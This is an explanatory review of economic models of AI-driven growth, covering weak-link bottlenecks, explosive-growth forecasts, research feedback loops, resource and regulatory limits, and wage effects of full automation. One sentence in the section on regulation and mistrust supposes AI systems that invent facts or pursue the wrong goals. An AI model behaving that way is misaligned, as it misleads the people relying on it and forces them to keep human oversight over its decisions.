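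They also look at what happened when computing became almost free. The share of US business income that went to computers and other information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. If tasks could easily replace one another, firms would have shifted so much work to computers that their share of income would have risen. The fall is good evidence that σ is below one. It doesn't show how far below, because firms were also giving computers new tasks, which pushed the share up.

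### Automation since 1950

A calculation about one free task cannot show how fast growth will rise, because firms keep automating new tasks. Jones and Tonetti therefore estimate how much automation contributed to past growth and use that estimate to simulate future growth. They revise their paper often, and version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, covers US private business from 1950 to 2023, with separate estimates for agriculture and four other industries.

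In their accounting, a firm replaces a worker with a machine at the point where the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than a person would. This leads to the equation

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (yearly improvement of machines − yearly improvement of people),

where baseline growth combines people getting better at their tasks with all sources of progress unrelated to automation.

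TFP rose by 1.2% a year over the period, while output per unit of labour, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, rose by 2.3%. Some of that 2.3% came from workers concentrating on fewer tasks as machines took over the rest. Jones and Tonetti estimate that firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ = 0.3, automation at that rate would have added at least 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percentage points, which leaves roughly −0.1% a year for baseline growth. Automation must then account for all the TFP growth. Since capital received 35% of income on average, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

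They then estimate that at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, even with machines improving just as quickly on the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, and further improvements would have added little to growth.

The words "at least" depend on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that the tasks firms automate take, on average, no less labour than the tasks people keep. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. For example, people are slow at long calculations, so doing them by hand takes a lot of labour, and firms have a strong reason to automate them. If firms had mostly automated tasks that took little labour, automation would have freed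 fewer workers, and more of past growth would have come from other sources.

The estimates of when tasks were automated are less reliable. No statistical agency records when machines took over each task, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For each industry, the tool listed essential tasks that people could in principle do, then estimated what percentage of each was automated in each decade. Averaged across tasks, the automated share of private business was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023 by these estimates.

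If the true rate of automation was only half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the case that automation drove most growth since 1950 largely disappears. In their January version, Jones and Tonetti found that freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated essentially all TFP growth, but they called their use of ChatGPT's estimates the key "weak link" in their results and said they planned to improve it. The direction of the finding seems plausible, but the percentages deserve little trust until someone independently determines when the tasks were automated.

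### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model to simulate the future. Output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines lead firms to automate more tasks, which raises output again. They run the model with two speeds of machine improvement.

In the simulation that continues the history of private business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, according to the March version. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. (These figures are slightly inconsistent, because a 13% lead by 2060 would require growth to reach about 2.5% by the early 2050s.) Whether machines can eventually do every task makes almost no difference for 75 years. If 3% of tasks stay human forever, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines can do every task, growth explodes, but not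 until the next century.

In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. Infinite income is impossible, so the date only marks where the model stops being usable. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth at 4.2%, far above the average US rate since then. If the same path began in 2026 instead, income would become infinite in the late 2060s.

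The results have changed with each revision. Jones presented newer figures in a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, and called the fast case "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the steady improvement of computer chips.

| Date of results | Income in 2060 above a path of constant growth, if history continues | Growth in 2040, if everything improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 19% | no such simulation |
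| March 2026 (Version 0.4) | 13% | just under 10% |
| May 2026 (talk) | 15% | 13% |

The slow case stays slow throughout. The fast case is more sensitive, as expected for a path that heads toward infinity, but even 13% growth in 2040 is well below the 30% that Epoch AI's default settings produce by 2035.

A quantity called Φ determines whether growth eventually explodes in the case where human tasks dwindle but never quite disappear. Each 1% of extra output pays for research and automation that eventually raise income by a further Φ%. If Φ is below one, the rounds of feedback shrink and growth settles at a constant rate. If it is above one, each round is larger than the last. Jones and Tonetti find a Φ of 0.95 if history continues and 2.06 in the computer case. They also give an approximation:

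Φ ≈ (improvement of people + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of total output.

For private business, Φ is (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or about 1. Raising the elasticity σ from 0.3 to 0.5, still within the published estimates, would lift Φ to 1.3. Growth would then also eventually explode if historical trends continued. Jones and Tonetti's rough formula for the waiting time, 1 ÷ ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate), gives about 170 years. For the computer case it gives 23 years, but in the full simulation the explosion takes about 40 years because the last weak links delay it. A somewhat higher elasticity would therefore not bring explosive growth within anyone's planning horizon, but much faster automation could.

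### Objections from those who expect faster growth

Critics of the model doubt that past figures apply to machines that can learn any task. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that nothing in the model is specific to AI, since its parts would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. Jones and Tonetti fit it to decades of data, while the most important evidence about AI comes from the last three to five years. AI may also change numbers that they treat as fixed, such as how much each discovery helps or hinders the next. Coey suggests adding "digital workers", a kind of labour that firms could expand by investing in AI.

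Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post on a later version that uses an elasticity of σ = 0.2, argues that the elasticity will stop mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour.

Jones and Tonetti's model allows for this. Within any task, a machine can fully replace a person, and σ describes only how tasks depend on each other. If machines could do every task, people would no longer limit output and growth would explode, whatever the value of σ. A digital worker would matter most if it could do the tasks that existing machines cannot. On this point, the two sides mainly disagree about when machines will be able to do the remaining tasks.

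Factors other than human labour may also limit growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources, and that slow organisational and political change can hold back growth. Bayesian Investor agrees that limits will remain after 2030 but expects them to come mostly from things like energy.

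Forecasts differ widely on when AI will take over hard-to-automate tasks. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, including caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth, and forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Bayesian Investor notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI, and relies on a graph by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which shows rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete.

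Jones and Tonetti address the possibility of faster automation with the computer simulation, which they added after the January version that Coey criticised. The simulation more than doubles the pace of automation but still assumes that machines improve at a rate some industry has already achieved. It cannot rule out the sudden arrival of machines that can do almost anything, which would be faster. Jones replies with the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after the US defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for them.

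The METR graph is strong evidence about work done on a computer. But free cognitive work alone raises output by only 19% in Jones and Tonetti's main case, and by 50% at σ = 0.5, so a forecast of 30% growth every year also needs robots that can do physical work. Bayesian Investor accepts this and says the arrival date of human-level robots probably explains nearly all of the disagreement with Jones. Bayesian Investor expects these robots around the end of this decade, arguing that robot software can now learn roughly as well as people can and that the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering. The two papers cited on robot dexterity support the claim that robots are learning difficult movements, but they are weak evidence that factories could build enough robots, cheaply enough, to replace most manual workers within a few years.

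A further objection, from Coey, is that companies will aim their research at the tasks holding back production, because those will also be the most profitable to improve. In Jones and Tonetti's model, by contrast, a single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks together. Coey adds that people and machines often do a task jointly, so better AI could make workers more productive at tasks it cannot take over.

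The model does allow new ways of doing an old task, as when farmers went from tilling by hand to ox-drawn ploughs and then to satellite-guided tractors. Jones and Tonetti could also reply that removing bottlenecks has always been profitable, so the past rate of automation already reflects firms' efforts to do so. Those efforts have often been slow. Jones says electricity and computers each changed the economy over about fifty years, and Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, puts the end of the transition to electric factories in the 1940s.

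But firms can also remove a weak link by redesigning the work so that nobody has to do the task. Jones and Tonetti's method misses this because they told ChatGPT to list only tasks that an industry performed both in 1950 and today, which excludes any task that firms had learned to do without. Their history therefore understates how well firms get around bottlenecks, though nobody has measured by how much. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building a model that includes them.

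## The case for explosive growth

Jones and Tonetti's model gives slow growth for decades, but even there growth explodes once machines can do every task. Economists who take growth of 30% a year seriously start by supposing that machines can do all or nearly all human work, then ask how fast the economy would grow. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek describe two ways AI could speed up growth. Machines could replace workers in production, so that output grows with the number of machines. AI could also take over research, so that new ideas no longer depend on the number of human researchers. They conclude that replacing workers would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone might not.

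### Machines that replace workers

Today, a firm that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to work with them. Each additional machine then adds less output, so lasting growth depends on technology that makes workers more productive. A machine that could do everything a worker does would remove this limit. Doubling the number of machines would then double output, and part of the extra output would go into building more machines.

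The resulting growth rate follows from simple bookkeeping. Each year people save part of the economy's output and invest it in new capital, while part of the old capital wears out. If output is proportional to capital, both grow at the same rate:

growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation.

US GDP was about $29 trillion in 2024. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the US capital stock at $70 trillion, so the economy produces about 41.4 cents of output a year per dollar of capital. Assuming round figures of 20% for saving and 5% for depreciation, growth would be 0.2 × 0.414 − 0.05, or about 3.3% a year. That is faster than the roughly 2% forecasters expect and would continue without new technology, but it is far from explosive.

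Much cheaper robots would change the result. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, labour accounts for 70% of production. If the price of a robot worker falls by 90%, the same money buys ten times as many robots, and output per dollar of capital rises by a factor of 10^0.7, or about five. The table starts with robots so expensive that a dollar of capital produces no more than it does now, then lowers their price.

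| Fall in the price of a robot worker | Output per dollar of capital | Growth with 20% saving, 5% depreciation | Growth with 40% saving, 5% depreciation | Growth with 20% saving, 30% depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.41 | 3% | 12% | −22% |
| 50% | $0.67 | 8% | 22% | −17% |
| 75% | $1.09 | 17% | 39% | −8% |
| 90% | $2.08 | 37% | 78% | 12% |

These growth rates hold as long as the technology does not improve. If output per dollar of capital rose by 2% a year, the 37% in the last row would reach about 46% after ten years and keep rising.

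To find out whether robots could be cheap enough, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the price of an AI worker from the computing power of the human brain. They use a cited estimate of about 10^15 operations a second, and calculate that a computer with that capacity costs about $15,000 at recent chip prices. With 165 million US workers, constant technology and little depreciation, their model gives growth of 30% a year at a saving rate of 20%, a typical rate for a Western country.

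This calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. The $15,000 figure is based on chips that last three years and so lose about a third of their value each year. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that with depreciation of 30%, the saving rate would have to be 40%, a level that some East Asian countries have reached. The figure also excludes the cost of a robot body. They mention industrial robots that cost about $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, people would have to save 83% of all output under their formula. At the high end of the brain estimates, 10^16 operations a second, people would have to save all output.

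Falling prices help with part of the problem. They estimate that the price of computing halves every two and a half years, so a tenfold fall takes a little over eight years. The price of robot bodies may not fall at the same rate. The calculation is therefore good evidence that AI office workers could become very cheap, but it leaves open whether AI builders and nurses would.

Growth could speed up even if machines can't do everything. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which robots can build more robots, while consumer services still need people. If the elasticity of substitution between robots and people in those services is one, and capital accounts for a third of their cost, consumption grows a third as fast as the number of robots. A robot stock growing at 37% a year would then raise consumption by 12% a year. With an elasticity below one, people remain the bottleneck and consumption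 barely accelerates.

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider a one-time jump in output. Suppose that a tenth of all tasks still need people, machines do the rest at almost no cost, and everyone moves to the remaining tasks. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, output rises 100-fold. With Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, the same formula gives a 27-fold rise. A 100-fold rise means growth above 30% a year if it takes 17 years, but only 12% a year if it takes 40. The jump would also require an extremely large number of machines. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computers could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, which is fewer than the number of human workers in the United States.

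### Research without a shortage of researchers

In 1966 the mathematician Irving J. Good wrote that an ultra-intelligent machine could design even better machines. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, cites Good and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones. Whether using AI to develop AI leads to ever faster progress depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

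Most economists who study the question use an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

Here A is the level of technology, I is the amount of research and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. The exponent λ measures how well research can be divided. If λ is one, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the gain is smaller because some of them duplicate each other's work.

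Suppose first that people do all the research. Technology can grow at a constant rate only if A^(−β) × I^λ stays constant, which requires

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of I.

So steady progress needs a steadily growing number of researchers. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) report that US research input grew by 5.15% a year between 1948 and 2014, while TFP grew by 1.41%. Dividing TFP growth by research input growth gives a λ/β of 0.27. The data come from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who prefer 0.32.

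Now suppose that AI does the research, and that better technology lets the same computers run proportionally more AI researchers. Then I = kA, where k is a constant, and the equation becomes

growth of A = θk^λ × A^(λ−β).

Research can set off an explosion by itself only if λ/β exceeds one. In that case, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), and A would become infinite after 1 ÷ ((λ − β) × initial growth rate) years. With λ at 0.7, β at 0.5 and initial growth of 50% a year, that takes ten years. If λ equals β, growth is constant, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down.

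### Is λ/β above one?

Erdil and colleagues estimated the ratio for the US economy and for five kinds of software. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals.

| Field | Estimate of λ/β | Uncertainty | Data on progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 | yearly TFP, 1948 to 2014 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 255 measurements, 2013 to 2024 |
| Linear programming (optimisation within limits) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | one average rate |
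| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | one average rate |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | one average rate |
| Logic solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | one average rate |

The chess estimate has the best data. It concerns Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose contributors test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues measured research input by the number of tests per day, and progress by how much less computing the program needed to play equally well.

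An estimate of 0.83 is only a little more than one standard error below one, so the data are compatible with an explosion. Even at 0.83, progress would slow gradually. With the best estimates of λ (0.39) and β (0.48), each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by only about 6%.

The choice of method matters more than the standard error. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so dividing the first by the second gives 2.4, far above one. Erdil and colleagues reject this shortcut because it works only when both have settled into steady growth. Their own estimate also has weaknesses. It includes a sudden jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network, and contributors may have run more tests when progress looked promising, which would confuse cause and effect. The number of tests is also a poor way to predict what more AI researchers would achieve,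 because they could not run more tests without more computing power.

Each of the four higher estimates is based on one average rate of progress and a count of people who published papers in the field. Erdil and colleagues call such results tentative. For the US economy, research and productivity rose together so steadily that 66 yearly observations contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. The data are even consistent with the measured research having had no effect on productivity.

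Trammell and Korinek give reasons why the ratio λ/β might be higher for AI researchers than for people. AI systems can be made larger as well as more numerous, whereas a human research team consists of separate brains that communicate slowly. A company can also copy its best system, while a growing human workforce has to take on less able researchers. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that without this decline in average ability, λ/β for the economy would be about 0.6. For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a ratio of about five, though chipmakers have also benefited from research in other industries.

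*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) offers a newer estimate, for AI research itself. Tadepalli argues that the standard equation implausibly treats enough weak researchers as equal to one brilliant one. In his model, AI progress has to increase the share of research tasks that AI can do, or the remaining human tasks will limit overall progress. It also has to reduce the computing power AI needs, or a fixed stock of chips will be spread over more and more tasks. Progress accelerates only if the return on each of these improvements exceeds one.

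Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the share of tasks, based partly on the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled every four to seven months. He estimates a return of 1.07 for running costs, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he combines the uncertainties and holds the number of chips and human researchers fixed, 49% of simulations produce an explosion. That share is zero among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments, so 49% may well be too high if computing for either is scarce.

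### Signs that AI already speeds up research

These models assume that AI can do a researcher's job, and there are signs that it already does parts of that job. AI companies report that their own AI systems speed up their research, as Tadepalli notes. But each company publishes different statistics, and it is unclear whether they are the right ones for predicting an explosion.

As an example from outside the AI companies, Trammell and Korinek point to the system for predicting how proteins fold that won Demis Hassabis a Nobel Prize in 2024. They also cite Babina and colleagues, who found that AI helps firms grow mainly by speeding up the development of new products. In the task ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, scientists and researchers were the most exposed of 11 groups of occupations. These ratings show where AI could help but don't measure how much faster research has become.

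The equation for research can be used to estimate the effect of a modest speed-up. Suppose AI saved every researcher seven hours in a 40-hour week, so that each could do about 21% more. If λ/β is 0.32, technology would eventually be about 6% more advanced than it would otherwise have been. Only about a third of that gain would arrive in the first ten years, adding roughly 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. This is about as much as some moderate projections of AI's effect on growth across the whole economy, and far too little for explosive growth.

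AI systems that could do all of a researcher's job would have a much larger effect. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. This capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years, and five more years at that pace would bring it to 640 million virtual researchers. If all of them did useful research, the world's research effort would be 65 times what it is now, and even with λ/β at 0.32, technology would eventually become almost four times as productive. Growth would be very fast for a while and then slow down.

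### Research and production together

An explosion becomes easier when research and production feed each other. Better technology raises output, higher output pays for more machines, and some of those machines do research. Trammell and Korinek derive the condition for an economy in which output is proportional to A × K^α, where K is capital and α is capital's share of income. If capital keeps pace with output, it is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If machines do all the research, so that I is proportional to K, then

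growth of A ∝ A^(λ/(1−α) − β).

Growth now accelerates when λ/β exceeds 1 − α, the share of production that investment cannot expand. With a labour share of 60%, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.6. Ekerdt and Wu's estimate is right at this threshold, while Bloom and colleagues' 0.32 is well below it. For 0.32 to be enough, machines would have to account for more than 68% of production, a figure that Erdil and Besiroglu also derive. The new condition makes explosive growth more plausible, because neither research nor production has to be fully automated. It also shows why self-improving software is not enough if the rest of the economy stays the same.

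In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend this reasoning to many sectors whose discoveries help one another. Better chips speed up software research, for example, and better software helps to design chips. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, they assume that AI automates all software research and 5% of research in other sectors. Under these assumptions, the simulation reaches a singularity, where the level of technology becomes infinite, within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

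The simulation behind the six-year figure takes full automation of software research as an input, so it does not predict when that will happen. Jones and Tonetti expect automation to be slow. The simulation does show that a small amount of automation outside software can make a large difference.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has put rough odds on each part of this process. It gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, which is close to Tadepalli's result. It gives better chip technology 65% and making more chips 80%. Forethought thinks all three together are even more likely to speed up AI progress, but this is a claim about AI, not GDP.

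Epoch AI's GATE model tries to simulate the whole process in one economy. The size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do, and the remaining computing power determines how many digital workers do them. Users can set, among other things, how much computing full automation requires, how wide the gap is between the computing needed to automate the first tasks and the last, how easily tasks can substitute for one another, and how costly it is to expand production quickly. Epoch AI assumes that full automation is eventually possible.

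Some of the model's simplifications lower projected growth and others raise it. The model is conservative in that it includes no technological progress outside AI. But, as Epoch AI notes, it also lets software replace people at every task without needing robots. The planner who runs the economy also knows the future, so the risk of a bad investment never delays spending. Users can add this uncertainty to the model, which tends to make investment come later.

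With the default settings of Epoch AI's model, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, according to the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. That growth depends on enormous early investment. In the simulations, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, because full automation could capture much of the roughly $50 trillion that workers around the world earn each year. That is fifty times the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Since nobody invested $25 trillion in 2025, the 2027 figure is no longer usable as a forecast. Epoch AI nevertheless concluded from the work that explosive growth could occur in a wider range of scenarios than it had thought.

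### Where the forecasts of very fast growth come from

Most published figures in this range are conditional. Erdil and Besiroglu think that if AI can do nearly all work, growth is about as likely as not to reach at least 30% a year at some point this century, and they call any probability below 20% unreasonably low. They cite a 2021 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, in which Tom Davidson put the chance at 30% under a similar condition. They also cite a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which growth rises from 4.3% a year to about 40% once machines do most jobs, because the economy then expands about as fast as computing does.

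These forecasts are less independent than they appear. Erdil and Besiroglu both worked on GATE, and Open Philanthropy funded their review. Davidson is the lead author of the six-year simulation, and Korinek co-wrote both that simulation and the review with Trammell. All the forecasts rely on Jones's equation or close variants of it. Their agreement shows that standard growth theory predicts very fast growth when machines replace people, which even sceptics such as Jones accept, but it adds little evidence that such machines will arrive soon.

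### Energy, land and materials

Even an economy run by machines needs energy, land and metals, so some limit must eventually stop growth, but current use of energy and land is far below what is available. According to Trammell and Korinek, people's energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface. Erdil and Besiroglu add that built-up areas cover 1.5 million of about 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If resource use rose in step with output at 30% a year, built-up areas would cover all habitable land after 16 years, and energy use would equal the sunlight reaching the surface after a little over 32. Greater efficiency would extend both periods.

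So the physical limits would allow at least a decade or two of explosive growth. Resources could still slow growth well before they run out, because the best sites and richest ores go first. Trammell and Korinek show how this works when natural resources earn a fixed share of income. Growth no longer accelerates without limit but settles at

growth = growth of technology ÷ resource share.

The resource share is now below 5%. At exactly 5%, technology that improved by 1% a year would support growth of 20%, compared with about 1.5% in an economy that also depends on human labour. With a share of 10%, growth would be 10%. The share would rise if resources became scarce and were hard to replace. Studies find that other inputs replace energy poorly in the short run but much better over longer periods, so the scarcity objection is strongest against forecasts of explosive growth within a few years.

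Construction speed may limit growth more than the supply of sunlight or land, because power stations, mines and chip factories take years to build. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, so an economy with AI would only have to double China's record to reach 30%. They also find that investment delays of a few years reduce the growth rate only slightly. But China is a weak precedent because it was catching up with richer countries and could copy existing factories. An economy growing at 30% would have to design much of what it built.

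### Experiments that take time

Research may depend on steps that adding researchers cannot shorten. A drug trial has to wait for patients to respond, and one experiment often has to finish before anyone can plan the next. Trammell and Korinek describe a version of growth theory in which such delays limit progress. Automating research then gets the economy to that limit sooner but does not raise the limit. The US data do not rule this out, because they fit an economy where λ and β are both close to zero as well as one where both are large.

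Some inventions also depend on experience that only a working economy provides. Language models improved rapidly once developers learned to use the text already on the internet. Further progress may require records of how people do their jobs, and Trammell and Korinek point out that even many AIs as capable as Einstein could run short of such information. GATE does not model data, and Epoch AI concedes that this could make its automation dates too early.

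The objection also has a financial version. Companies pay for research because a new product earns profits until a better one replaces it. If AI made inventions arrive much faster, each would earn money for a shorter time, and companies might invest less in research. In some models this effect is strong enough that automating research does not raise growth.

One reply to the first objection is that AI systems may be better than people at dividing research into parts that can run in parallel, and that better hardware could help them do so further. The ceiling on progress would rise as technology improved. Trammell and Korinek think one can only speculate today about whether it would rise fast enough for an explosion. The reply is more convincing for software, where an experiment is a computer program, than for drug trials, so software research could accelerate for years before medicine does.

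### Regulation and mistrust

Governments could limit the size of training runs, ban AI from hospitals and courtrooms unless a person supervises it, or use copyright law to keep data from developers. Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation seriously as an obstacle but think it unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They expect the economic and military rewards to be so large that some countries would refuse to restrict AI. Enforcement would also get harder, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control, rather than nuclear power, which regulation held back.

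Their historical example is Britain, which restricted the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep its industrial technology to itself. Smugglers got both out anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans.

The example shows that a government can rarely keep a valuable technology from spreading abroad. It is weaker evidence about whether rules can slow a technology's use at home, which would be enough to prevent growth of 30% a year there. Building permits, professional licences and safety approvals don't require worldwide agreement or surveillance. They could prevent such growth without stopping automation, because spreading a 100-fold gain over 40 years instead of 17 lowers growth to 12% a year. Regulation therefore seems a more serious obstacle to explosive growth than Erdil and Besiroglu allow, though a weak one to growth several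 times faster than today's.

AI that people cannot trust would have a similar effect. If AI systems sometimes invent facts or pursue the wrong goals, firms will keep people in charge of important decisions, and those decisions will become weak links. In Erdil and Besiroglu's pessimistic case, people keep a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution is one-third. Output then rises only eightfold, which would count as explosive growth only if it happened within about eight years. Some customers may also insist on a human teacher or therapist, which would limit output in the same way.

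Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections and rate each as unlikely or very unlikely to block explosive growth. They still put the odds of explosive growth at only about even, because the chance that at least one obstacle blocks it can be high even if each is unlikely to. They warn against multiplying the probabilities, because the obstacles are not independent. For example, if intelligence turns out to be less useful than they expect, automation will be slower, regulation easier and investment lower.

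### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus instead proposed looking in economic data for signs of an approaching explosion. If machines were about to drive growth by themselves, they should already be replacing workers easily, capital's share of income should be rising, computers and software should be a fast-growing share of capital, and growth should be speeding up. In his 2021 paper, he found little sign of any of this. Trammell and Korinek report that extending the tests to 2025 does not change the result, and that the supply chains for robots and computers show little evidence of an explosion either.

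They reply that these tests suit an explosion that begins with factories and robots, which would need years of visible investment. One that begins with AI research might come with almost no warning. US spending on information-processing equipment is still less than 2% of GDP, so a large change inside AI companies could happen before it showed up in the national accounts.

This is a fair answer, but it means that ordinary economic data can offer little advance support for the research-driven version. Better evidence would come from inside the AI companies. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI research can accelerate by itself, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Nordhaus's tests remain useful for an explosion in the whole economy, because robots and power stations have to appear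 in investment figures before they can raise output by 30% a year.

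## What full automation would do to wages

Explosive growth would not necessarily make workers richer. The average wage equals labour's share of income multiplied by output per worker, so wages can rise while the share falls if output grows fast enough. Suppose output triples from 100 to 300 while labour's share drops from 60% to 15%. Workers' total income falls from 60 to 45, and capital owners' income rises from 40 to 255. With a share of 15%, output would have to quadruple for workers to earn as much as they did at the start.

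In most growth models, labour's share of income falls towards zero once machines can do everything. The models differ on whether wages rise, stagnate or collapse while that happens.

### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh break work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading a student's expression, and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do harder tasks each year, and only people can do the rest.

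Automating a task frees workers for the remaining ones, which raises output and pay, but it also crowds them into fewer tasks, which lowers pay. Labour stays scarce as long as there is more capital per automated task than labour per human task. Once that is no longer true, some people return to tasks that machines can do, and a worker earns no more than a unit of capital does.

Wages can fall abruptly after rising. In an example with ten times as much capital as labour and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.2, wages rise almost sevenfold until machines do a little over 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time machines do 91%.

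That example holds the amount of capital fixed. If people invest, new machines make labour scarcer again, so wages depend on whether automation or investment moves faster. The table applies Korinek and Suh's formulas and main parameters to an economy where some tasks are always too hard for machines.

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
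| 5% | 10% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 12% | 12% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| More than 18% | wages collapse, then stagnate |

Jones and Tonetti put the historical rate of automation at about 1.7%, so automation would have to become ten times faster to make wages collapse. But that limit of 18% assumes very high investment. If people saved 30% of output, the limit would be 5%.

If human tasks have a maximum difficulty, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse however much people save. If this takes 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. Korinek and Suh's parameters imply a final wage about 64% below the starting one. In a further scenario, AI automates many tasks quickly but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages also collapse in this case, but start to recover around the ninth year,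 once investment has caught up.

The tasks humans can do probably have a maximum difficulty, because the human brain has finite computing power. If some tasks are never automated, it will probably be because people want humans to do them.

The 64% is less certain than the direction of the change. Trammell and Korinek point out that present-day data fit many versions of this model equally well, each with a different wage after full automation. That wage depends on how productive people would be, compared with machines, at tasks machines have taken over, and there is little evidence of this in today's economy.

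### Where the 18% growth comes from

The same parameters produce the 18% growth that people often quote from Korinek and Suh. Once machines can replace people everywhere, output is proportional to capital, and households choose how much to save. The growth rate is then

(output per unit of capital − depreciation − impatience) ÷ aversion to uneven consumption = (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04) ÷ 2 = 18%.

Impatience is the rate at which people discount the future. To reach 18% growth, people have to save 56% of what the economy produces. At a saving rate of 20%, the economy would not grow, because new investment would only replace worn-out machines. The 18% therefore depends on assumptions about saving and the productivity of capital at least as much as on AI. Technological progress other than automation would raise growth, but the model leaves it out.

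### Wages tied to the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy in which AI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and the stock of computing grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work (probably including food, energy and logistics), which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work (probably including crafts and hospitality), which doesn't.

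Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people. A worker who does the same job is then worth the computing that he or she saves:

wage = value of a unit of computing × units of computing needed to do the worker's job.

People in supplementary work can earn less than this but never more, because at a higher wage it would pay to automate them.

The value of a unit of computing settles at a constant, so wages stop growing while output rises with the stock of computing. If machines supplied ten times as much computing as all human brains, labour's share would be at most one-eleventh, or 9%. At a thousand times, the share would be 0.1%, but the wage would be the same. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers can currently perform 10^21 operations a second, and a brain 10^15 to 10^18. By these estimates, eight billion brains still have at least 8,000 times the capacity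 of all computers.

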